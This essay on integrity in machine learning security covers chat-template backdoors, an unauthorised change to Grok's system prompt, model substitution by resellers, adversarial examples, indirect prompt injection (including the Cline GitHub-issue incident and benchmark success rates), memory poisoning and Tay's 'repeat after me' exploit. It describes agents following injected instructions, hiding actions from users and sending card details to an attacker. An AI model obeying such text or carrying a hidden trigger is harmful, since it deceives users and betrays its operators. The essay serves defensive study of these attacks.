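The file that delivers a model can cause two kinds of harm. The better known is *malware*, a program that attacks the computer that opens the file. Files in some older formats, such as Python's Pickle, can run code as soon as a user loads them. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others using the same weakness were still turning up a year later.

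Malware hidden in a model file can steal passwords while the model still gives good answers, whereas a backdoored model can give dangerous answers without running any forbidden code. Microsoft makes the same distinction and recommends ordinary malware scanners as the first defence against hidden code, though these scanners aren't designed to evaluate a model's answers.

A *chat template* falls between the two. Language models read one continuous text, so a small program has to combine the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, with markers to show who wrote what. GGUF files store this program alongside the weights, and it runs on every request, though most people think of it as formatting.

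Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, left the weights unchanged but altered the chat templates to add a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a certain phrase. They tested 18 models from seven families with 500 factual questions in each condition. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and fell to 14.8% with the altered template and the phrase "please answer precisely". The phrase alone or the altered template alone made almost no difference.

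The wrong answers were plausible. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become, one model said a doctor instead of a priest. In another test, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server at checkout in all four trials, then completed the purchase as normal.

When Fogel and colleagues uploaded models with altered templates to Hugging Face, its security scan raised no warning. The scanners worked as designed, since the templates contained no malware and used only standard features. Defences against prompt injection performed poorly. They look for instructions hidden in documents or web pages, but the template places its instruction where the operator's would be. One defence more than halved the attack's success rate on one model, but left the agent unable to complete any of its legitimate tasks.

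Unlike a billion weights, a template is readable, so users can compare it line by line with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues object that this would raise too many false alarms, because many companies customise their templates for good reasons. That objection seems weaker for a public hub than for a company's own system. The researchers counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, so reviewing each template once would be tedious but feasible.

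### The system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest part of the specification to change, because it is plain text and a new version takes effect without training. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things.

xAI's explanation, which appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, was that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies and core values.

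xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company also said it would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without a review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It already had a review process, but whoever made the unauthorised change had got around it. In February, xAI had blamed another unauthorised change after Grok briefly censored some sources.

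If xAI's account is right, this was a clear failure of model integrity, because the prompt in use was not the one the company had authorised. Comparing the live prompt with the last approved version would have revealed the change, which a hash of the weights couldn't have done. Publishing the prompts is less conclusive, because outsiders can read them on GitHub but can't confirm that Grok is running them.

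This definition of integrity depends heavily on who approved a change. If xAI's managers had reviewed and accepted the same sentence, Grok would have given the same answers with its integrity intact. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company later withdrew other changes to the prompt because of what Grok said. If xAI had approved those changes, they were a mistake, not tampering.

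### A failure without an attacker

For several weeks, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of requests. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

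The second bug was a configuration error that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third involved a compiler and numerical precision. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software chooses among the likely ones. Some of this arithmetic used 16-bit numbers and some 32-bit, so different parts of the system could compute different most likely tokens, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped altogether. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a second fault in the compiler. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether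 debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has since replaced the faulty step with an exact calculation and developed more sensitive tests, which it said it would run continuously on the live service.

Anthropic's own staff deployed the changes that caused the trouble, and no attacker was involved. Checking that every change had approval would have caught xAI's problem with Grok but not Anthropic's, because Anthropic had authorised its changes without knowing what they would do. Only tests of the running system's behaviour could have found these faults.

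### Which model is the customer using?

Anthropic could examine its own servers, but a customer who pays for a model over the internet only sends text and gets text back. The customer cannot hash the model file or inspect the prompt or compiler, and the provider might be running a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, and tested three of the services, labeled A, E and H, on eight models each. Their main method was *fingerprinting*, which means sending a service a fixed set of questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. The table gives the closest match in each case.

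| Model advertised | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as advertised | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as advertised |
| GPT-5-mini | as advertised | as advertised | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | as advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | as advertised | as advertised | as advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | as advertised | as advertised | as advertised |
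| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as advertised | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as advertised | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 combinations, or 45.8%, matched a different model. Three others matched the right model, but less closely than usual. In a trial with six services whose models the researchers knew, the method wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At the 3% rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm, so false alarms are unlikely to account for all 11.

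Not all of the 11 mismatches look like fraud. A service would save a great deal of money by selling a small open model such as GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, but four of the mismatches point to a newer or larger model from the same company, which a cheat would have little reason to supply. Those services may have redirected requests for convenience, or the fingerprints of related models may be hard to tell apart.

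In the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a test of medical knowledge through Google's official service, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet it was one of the two models whose fingerprint matched everywhere, so the resellers may have been running the right model with the wrong settings, or passing along damaged requests. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

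A substituted model can also score nearly as well as the original on some tests. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B, the model that service H seems to have supplied in its place, scored 42.9%. The gap was clear only on a harder mathematics test, where they scored 14.4% and 3.3%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantised models score so close to the originals on standard benchmarks that a customer with a limited budget would struggle to notice the difference.

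More specialised audits do better. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested one that estimates how much of a service's output comes from some other model. The estimate was 0.53 when another model had completely replaced the advertised one, and 0.04 when the provider had only slightly changed the randomness setting. So the audit can distinguish a swap from a harmless adjustment, even though it badly underestimates the swap's extent.

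All these methods evaluate the answers a customer received during the test. A provider can change its model the next day, or send only some requests to a cheaper one. Unless the provider can prove what its hardware is running, the customer has to keep testing.

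## What happens when only the data a model runs on is tampered with?

A model can give wrong answers if somebody tampers with the emails, photographs or web pages it reads, even if the provider could prove that it runs exactly the model it advertises, with the approved code and system prompt. The spammer did this by rewording a message until its score fell from 6 to 4, without changing the filter's threshold.

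### Many small changes that add up

A filter that looks at a single number forces the spammer to make one large change. Most models combine many features, so an attacker can spread the change too thinly for anyone to notice. The simplest such model is linear and computes the score

*w* · *x* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>

where each *x*<sub>i</sub> is a feature of the input and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. If the attacker can change each feature by at most *e*, the score moves furthest when every change pushes it the same way. The largest possible shift is then

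*e*(|*w*<sub>1</sub>| + |*w*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*w*<sub>n</sub>|)

If a filter has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, changing one feature by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.001. But changing every feature by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. A message that scored 0.8 above the threshold would then get through.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided the direction of each one, the typical shift would be 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. With *n* weights of equal size, the attacker's shift is √*n* times the typical random shift. This ratio is about 3 for 10 features, 32 for 1,000, and 388 for a small colour photograph stored as 150,528 numbers. A model with many inputs can therefore tolerate ordinary noise well and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

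Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and applied it to deep networks, which aren't linear. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. They took the gradient with respect to the input instead, and moved every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss. One network then misclassified 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. Changing the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record was enough to alter another network's answer.

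Researchers disagree about whether this explains why deep networks are vulnerable. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, treats the large number of inputs as a potential cause of vulnerability in linear classifiers. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are far from linear even close to an ordinary input, and less linear in the attacker's direction than in a random one. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features of an image that people don't perceive. The arithmetic is exact for linear models, but for deep networks it's better evidence that an attack requiring little computation exists than of why that attack works.

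### Defences against evasion

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried *adversarial training*, which adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. It reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on randomly altered digits instead left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, as expected from the coin-toss calculation.

Many later defences failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that got past ten methods of detecting altered inputs and another that defeated 13 defences. They consider three approaches resilient. Adversarial training is one, though it usually makes a model less accurate on clean inputs. *Randomised smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. For some inputs, this guarantees that small changes can't alter the result.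 *Formal verification* proves mathematically that no change within a given limit will alter the answer, but it takes a lot of computation and scales poorly to large networks. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still called resisting evasion without losing accuracy an open problem.

Real attackers often don't need mathematics to evade a model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fake login pages. The detector was unsure about 4,600 pages, and 100 of them turned out to be attempts at evasion that used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. In another case, US prosecutors said a man used wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face recognition service.

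### Text that acts as a command

An ordinary mail program displays an email without following instructions in it, whereas a language model receives its instructions and any retrieved documents as a single text, assembled by the chat template. The model has only learned to use the markers between the parts, and nothing enforces the separation. A sentence in a document can therefore work as a command, which makes prompt injection possible.

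Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

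The damage can be greater when the model can run programs. In December 2025, Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, set up Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports posted on its GitHub page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it. Instructions in a report's title could therefore make Claude run an attacker's code. The attacker could then tamper with stored files that Cline's release process used later, and so obtain the credentials for publishing the company's software.

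Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, but Cline acted only after Khan made it public on February 9. The company removed the automated sorting within 30 minutes but then deleted the wrong credential, leaving the exposed one active. On February 17, someone used the exposed credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate program. The version stayed available for about eight hours.

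Cline traces the exposed credential to the prompt injection flaw, but the post-mortem doesn't identify a malicious report or show how the theft happened. According to a statement in the AI Incident Database, Khan said the tests were on a copy of Cline's project. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was unclear who was responsible or what they wanted. The flaw and the unauthorised release are well documented, but the link between them rests on Cline's account.

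### How often do the attacks work?

Dziemian and colleagues held a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, two of Amazon's Nova models, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL and Meta's SecAlign-70B. An attempt normally counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

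The attackers had unusual advantages, since they could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. The researchers therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a low success rate per attempt offers little protection against somebody who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 63%. The actual chances vary by task, and no attack made Opus 4.5 misbehave in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The few attacks that worked on it also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

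*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a newer evaluation, tested 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba on 40 longer command-line tasks, with malicious instructions hidden in the files and messages the models would come across. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short.

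These rates also depend on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% worked again.

They tested defences on five models, using tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Safety classifier (Llama Guard) | 44.0% |
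| Safety classifier (Qwen Guard) | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing what the agent reads | 41.9% |
| Marking where each piece of text came from | 25.7% |
| Telling the agent to ignore injected instructions | 14.3% |

The most effective defence was also the simplest, though one in seven attacks still succeeded. It lowered one model's completion rate on its real tasks by 16.9 percentage points but improved the results of two others. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a defence can easily get past some defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero, much as happened with the early defences against evasion.

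### Documents and memories that stay

A malicious document in a *retrieval store*, a collection that an assistant searches before answering, can affect everyone who uses the store, while a malicious email usually reaches one person's assistant. The retrieval system typically converts each document and question into a vector, then gives the model the few documents whose vectors are closest to the question's.

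Suppose a company's assistant searches 50,000 internal documents, and somebody adds a page with a false step for changing a supplier's bank details. If 200 employees ask how to do this over the next year, all of them may get the false step. The other documents matter only if they match the question better, so they don't dilute the false page the way clean training data can dilute poisoned data. Checking a hash of the store wouldn't help much to detect the tampering, since staff are supposed to add and edit pages all the time.

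Retrieval makes the damage easier to trace and undo. The system can list the documents behind an answer, and deleting the bad one keeps it out of later searches. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023) add in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* that a retrieval system can enforce each document's access rules when it answers, whereas training usually ignores them.

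Many assistants also store notes about a user and read them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to exploit this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts like this from 31 companies, all real businesses and one of them a security firm. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. But researchers have shown that such attacks can work. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory.

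### Faulty model or unauthenticated input?

None of these attacks changes the model specification. Hashes of the weights, the code and the system prompt all match, so model integrity holds even though the output is wrong. Data integrity often holds too, at least in the narrow sense. For example, a malicious GitHub issue does come from the account that posted it, and Claude reads it exactly as it was written.

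One interpretation of these failures is that the model is flawed because it isn't robust enough. A person can still read the altered digits and wouldn't follow instructions in a marketing email. If so, the remedies are adversarial training, tests by skilled attackers, and choosing models that do well in those tests. The competition results support this interpretation, because models differed widely and newer ones can be much more robust. When Dziemian and colleagues ran a fixed set of successful attacks on more models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

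The other reading is that the system is at fault for accepting input without checking its source. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, classifies prompt injection as a failure of "input integrity", meaning the quality and authenticity of the data entering a system. They recommend protecting it by authenticating data sources, signing sensor readings and comparing information from independent channels. These measures would catch a forged sender or a doctored sensor feed.

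Authentication does little when the attacker is the genuine author. A spammer's email can carry a valid signature, and a camera can accurately record a road sign with misleading stickers on it. Cline's system was meant to read messages from strangers. When a user clicks a "Summarize with AI" button, the text it supplies even arrives as the user's own request.

Prompt injection poses a different problem for robustness alone, because the text may not show whether the model should obey it. Installation guides, for example, are full of commands that a coding agent is supposed to run. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a necessary part of its job and carried them out alongside the user's task. It completed that task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have been satisfied.

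How much authority a piece of text should have is the main question here, and it is separate from whether the text is genuine. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and stop untrusted text from controlling its actions. Cline reached a similar conclusion and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. Such limits still work when an injection fools the model, though they also make the agent less useful. Evasion looks more like a robustness problem, since a spam filter has to process the attacker's messages to do its job.

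### When run-time data becomes training data

Stored memory already makes using a model less distinct from training it, because what an assistant reads today affects its answers next month, even though the weights stay the same. Users can usually read and delete a stored note, which they can't do with a change to the weights.

User ratings can also affect the model itself, because developers can use them to train its next version. An attacker who can't write training examples may still influence which of the model's own answers count as good ones. Suppose 100 honest users compare two answers, and 60 prefer the first. If the developer follows the majority, 21 fake accounts that vote for the second answer reverse the result, 61 to 60, without altering any text or anyone else's vote. The spammers who reported spam to Gmail as "not spam" used the same method.

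In *continual learning*, a model keeps training on the data it receives in use. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain it on recent sensor readings because the plant's normal behaviour drifts. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the readings of a tampered sensor, so that the detector learns to accept them and later misses the real attack. Each retraining changes the hash of the weights, but the operator authorised the retraining and will record the new hash as correct.

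### What went wrong with Tay

The most famous example of a model corrupted by its users is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and shut down about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and sexist messages. In the usual account, Tay learned to talk like this from internet trolls, which would make it a case of data poisoning through continual learning. Microsoft encouraged this view in its first statement, which said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016).

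The surviving messages suggest a simpler cause for much of it. Tay had a function that made it repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that reviewed the tweets and the discussions on the message board 4chan, found that users there had been trying to provoke Tay since 11 a.m. without doing much damage. At about 4:50 p.m. someone found the function by chance, and five minutes later instructions for using it were on 4chan. The blog first said that Tay had absorbed the repeated phrases and reused them, but withdrew the claim after finding no evidence for it.

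Not every offensive message fits this explanation. When a user asked about the comedian Ricky Gervais, Tay brought up Hitler without being told to repeat anything. A press account in the AI Incident Database attributes this to language Tay had picked up from trolls. Exploring Possibility Space describes it as an ordinary mistake by software that assembles sentences from a large body of text. The blog's author had no access to Tay's code, and a single reply can't show which explanation is right.

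Chatbots can learn abuse from users. The same blog quotes a developer whose bot became racist within a day or two, apparently because of one especially hostile person, and still made occasional racist remarks months later. The evidence that Tay learned from users is much weaker than the evidence that it repeated what they said. Microsoft could have stopped the repetition by removing one function, but it would also have had to remove anything Tay had learned from the trolls.

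## How does integrity in machine learning differ from integrity in the classic security triad?

Published accounts classify the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay differently. Vassilev and colleagues list it as the first real-world poisoning attack. The essay on Schneier on Security lists it as a failure of "processing integrity", because a command made Tay repeat whatever users typed. Under the older definition of integrity in computer security, it may not have been an integrity failure, because Twitter users sent Tay messages as Microsoft had invited them to, and there is no sign that anybody changed its code without permission. The word "integrity" gained a second meaning when security researchers began to study machine learning, and many arguments about AI security mix the two meanings.

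### What the triad protects

US law defines information security as protection from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction", and NIST uses the same wording in its glossary. This protection is meant to provide the three goals of the triad. Confidentiality mainly concerns access and disclosure, integrity concerns modification and destruction, and availability concerns disruption.

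Under the legal definition, a change violates integrity if it is "improper". A bank's ledger can change all day without losing its integrity, as long as the people and programs changing it are authorized to do so. An intruder violates the ledger's integrity even by correcting a mistake in it. The definition in NIST's glossary also includes *non-repudiation*, meaning that whoever made a change can't later deny it.

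Integrity in this sense preserves whatever trust the data deserved at the start. UC Davis' *Lecture 7, April 13* (2026), from a course on computer security, separates integrity models from trust models. An integrity model gives the conditions under which changes keep data trustworthy, while a trust model deals with whether the data deserved trust before any changes. That initial trust is usually a small problem for a bank, but it is the main problem for a model trained on the open web.

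### Biba's falling labels

In 1977, Kenneth Biba proposed rules for stopping unreliable data from contaminating reliable data. Every running program and every file gets an integrity level, and a higher level means more confidence that the program works correctly or that the data is accurate. Under Biba's *low-water-mark* rule, a program *s* that reads a file *o* drops to the file's level if that is lower than its own:

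*i*(*s*) = min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*))

A program that reads data at a lower integrity level drops to that level and may then write only to files at or below it. For example, a program at level 3 that reads a web page at level 1 drops to level 1 and can no longer change a file at level 2 or 3.

These rules guarantee that when information passes from one file to another through any chain of programs, the last file's level is no higher than the first's. The level can't rise because each program in the chain is at or below the level of everything it has read and can write only at or below its own level.

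Biba wasn't writing about machine learning, and applying the rules to it is an extrapolation, though a simple one. A training program that reads a stranger's comment falls to the level of that comment, and so do the weights it writes. A trillion tokens from trusted experts plus one page from a stranger get the same label as the page. When the model is in use, each output depends on the weights and the input, so its level is

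*i*(*y*) = min(*i*(*w*), *i*(*x*))

and every answer gets the lowest label, even if the question came from the company's own staff.

The label has some basis, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. But every web-trained model gets the same label, whether or not anyone poisoned it, so it can't help a buyer choose between two of them. UC Davis describes a similar defect in ordinary systems, where integrity levels can only fall, and eventually no program can use anything important.

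Two variants keep a program's level from falling, but neither helps much here. In the strict version, usually called the Biba model, a program can't read anything below its level, so a trusted training program could not read the web. In the ring version, levels stay fixed and any program may read anything, which is closer to what AI developers do. According to the lecture, the guarantee still holds in the ring version. But the ring version's rules seem to let a level 3 program read a level 1 page and copy it into a level 3 file, which the guarantee should prevent.

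Designers of AI agents have recently revived integrity labels that fall, applying them to run-time data. *SPA* (2026) gives each piece of data one label for secrecy and another for integrity. When an agent combines two pieces, the result takes the higher secrecy and the lower integrity. A summary based on a confidential contract and a random web page is therefore secret and untrusted. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a policy that permits an action only if the model's decision to take it rests entirely on trusted sources. An agent under this policy could read a marketing email but could not follow an instruction in it to delete a message.

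Nobody yet knows how to track these labels through a language model. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the only safe assumption is that an output carries the labels of everything in the input, even a document the model ignored. This assumption can stop an agent from doing legitimate work, such as following installation instructions from an outside website. The paper suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much each input contributed to the output.

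These labels apply to what the model reads. If the weights of a model trained on web data also had a Biba label, every decision would rest partly on untrusted data, and the *Flowsh* policy would block every action. A system that uses such a policy must therefore treat the model itself as trusted.

### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

David Clark and David Wilson published a different model in 1987, based on the way businesses keep their accounts. Data has integrity in their model when it satisfies stated constraints. UC Davis uses a bank as the example:

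today's balance = yesterday's balance + deposits − withdrawals

If yesterday's balance was $100 and the customer deposited $50 and withdrew $30, today's balance must be $120, regardless of who enters it.

Only certified programs, which Clark and Wilson call *transformation procedures*, may change the protected data, and each must take the data from one valid state to another. Users can run only the procedures assigned to them. Every run is logged, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it. That last rule is meant to stop unreviewed changes like the one to Grok's prompt.

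Clark and Wilson also have a rule for untrusted input, such as a number that a customer types at a keyboard. A procedure that takes such input must reject it or turn it into valid data, and must do so correctly for every possible value. Untrusted data can therefore become trusted, which the low-water-mark rule never allows. The certifier has to approve only the procedure, not each item, which seems ideal for a training set too large for anyone to read.

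Applied to a web-trained model, the rule would treat web pages as untrusted input, filtering and training as the procedure, and the weights as its output. This is again an extrapolation, and it fails in two places. The first is the constraint, because nobody can write an equation for valid weights as a bank can for a valid balance. Developers can test the model's answers, but a backdoored model passes any test that doesn't include the trigger.

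The second is the guarantee for every possible input. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs of the strongest kind found in cryptography. A result that Papernot and colleagues describe even sets a limit on what any algorithm could guarantee. To keep a model's error rate at or below ε, the share β of training examples that an attacker can alter must satisfy

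β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1 and the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Above that share, no learning algorithm can guarantee 90% accuracy against every attacker. A developer could still satisfy Clark and Wilson by rejecting bad training sets, but would first have to recognise them.

Vassilev and colleagues describe defences that provide a narrower certificate by dividing the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining the results. Suppose 100 such models vote on a message, and 70 call it spam. One poisoned example lies in only one part, so it can change only one vote. Nineteen poisoned examples could reduce the majority to 51 against 49 but could not overturn it. This certifies one answer against a limited number of poisoned examples, which is much less than Clark and Wilson require. It would also be a poor way to build a large language model, since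 each of the 100 models would learn from only a hundredth of the data.

*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023) proposes separate integrity certificates for the training data, the training process and the finished model. A certifier would check, for example, that nobody can alter the dataset and that the packaged model is tamper-proof. The example for the training process is a specification that includes adversarial training. Adversarial training concerns how well the model handles hostile input, not whether someone has tampered with it, so the proposal combines two different ideas of integrity. A model with all three certificates could still have learned something harmful from an unaltered dataset.

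### How machine learning changed the word

The second meaning goes back at least to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). Its main example is an intrusion detection system, software that learns to distinguish normal network traffic from attacks. The paper defines an integrity attack as one that makes the system classify an intrusion as normal, which is called a *false negative*. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives (normal traffic classified as an attack) that the system becomes effectively unusable.

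The choice of words makes more sense in Barreno and colleagues' 2010 paper, which starts from the detector's job as a guard. The integrity goal is to keep attackers away from the system's assets, and the availability goal is to keep them from disrupting normal work. An intruder the detector misses might go on to alter protected files, which would violate integrity in the classic sense. But the attack is called an "integrity attack" because the detector missed the intruder, whatever the intruder does afterwards.

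Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that looks at which words a message contains but ignores their order. Before sending the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", a spammer sends a harmless-looking message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If the filter learns from the harmless-looking message that these words are legitimate, it will let the pitch through. Barreno and colleagues classify this as an integrity attack, though both messages arrive exactly as the spammer wrote them.

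Papernot and colleagues broadened the definition in 2016. They added privacy to the triad as a fourth goal and divided the four into two pairs. Attackers who target confidentiality or privacy try to extract information about the model or its training data, while those who target integrity or availability try to affect the model's outputs. Under their definition, an integrity attack produces an output of the attacker's choosing.

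This means that an attack on integrity need not cause false negatives. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that accepts the wrong person, which is a false positive. Barreno and colleagues usually associate false positives with attacks on availability. The difference arises because a false positive makes a spam filter block a legitimate message but makes a face scanner let a stranger in.

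The boundary between integrity and availability is also less clear in machine learning. An attacker who makes a self-driving car detect a nonexistent obstacle has violated integrity by controlling its output, but if the car stops and blocks a motorway, the attack also denies service to everyone behind it. Papernot and colleagues conclude that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation" and makes sense only for the whole system.

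In a March 2025 NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce what the attacker wants. NIST's glossary still has the older legal definition.

Their taxonomy still covers what the attacker altered, since it also sorts attackers by what they control, such as training data or source code. For generative models, it adds outside resources, such as web pages that the model reads in use. But these are now the attacker's *means*. An attack is an integrity violation because it makes the model misperform, not because it alters one of them, and someone can cause the same misperformance by editing the weights or rewording an input.

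### An object's history and a model's behaviour

An investigator checks integrity in the classic sense by comparing an object with the version its owner authorised, which requires a record of that version. Checking integrity in the machine learning sense means comparing a model's outputs with what the model was supposed to do, so the investigator needs a statement of its purpose. Some events violate integrity under only one of these definitions, and some under neither.

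| Event | Unauthorised change to model or data? | Integrity violation under Vassilev and colleagues' definition? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits a weights file to plant a backdoor | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder changes one weight, with no effect on any output | Yes | No |
| A spammer rewords a message so that it passes a filter | No | Yes |
| A stranger posts false claims online, a developer collects them, and the model repeats them as the stranger hoped | No | Yes |
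| Anthropic's engineers deploy a faulty configuration | No | No |

Anthropic's bugs are in neither category because Vassilev and colleagues require deliberate interference and leave ordinary design and implementation flaws to others. So their definition, though it concerns behaviour, is narrower than "the model works properly".

The second event shows why a definition based on behaviour can be hard to apply. No one can try every input, so an investigator who finds an unexplained change to one weight can't be sure it has no effect. It's reasonable to treat the change as a security incident without waiting for a wrong answer. The fourth event is a problem for the classic definition, because the attacker has succeeded even though every record is in order.

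Like the classic definition of integrity, the machine learning definition depends on someone's authority, because someone has to decide what the model is for. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, accept that without regulation this is usually the developer. If a developer trains a model to output the claim that elephants can fly, that false output meets the developer's objectives.

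### Attempts to separate the two again

Banerjee and Aarne return to a meaning close to the classic one. They define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour, and apply it to the weights, the training data and the infrastructure for training and running the model. The word "secret" covers a case that "unauthorized" might miss, in which a senior employee has permission to change the model but hides what the change does.

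They then classify attacks by their effect. *Sabotage* makes a model less capable, and *subversion* makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from political bias to backdoors to what they call secret loyalties, where a model would work for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They say current models lack the abilities that secret loyalties require but may soon have them.

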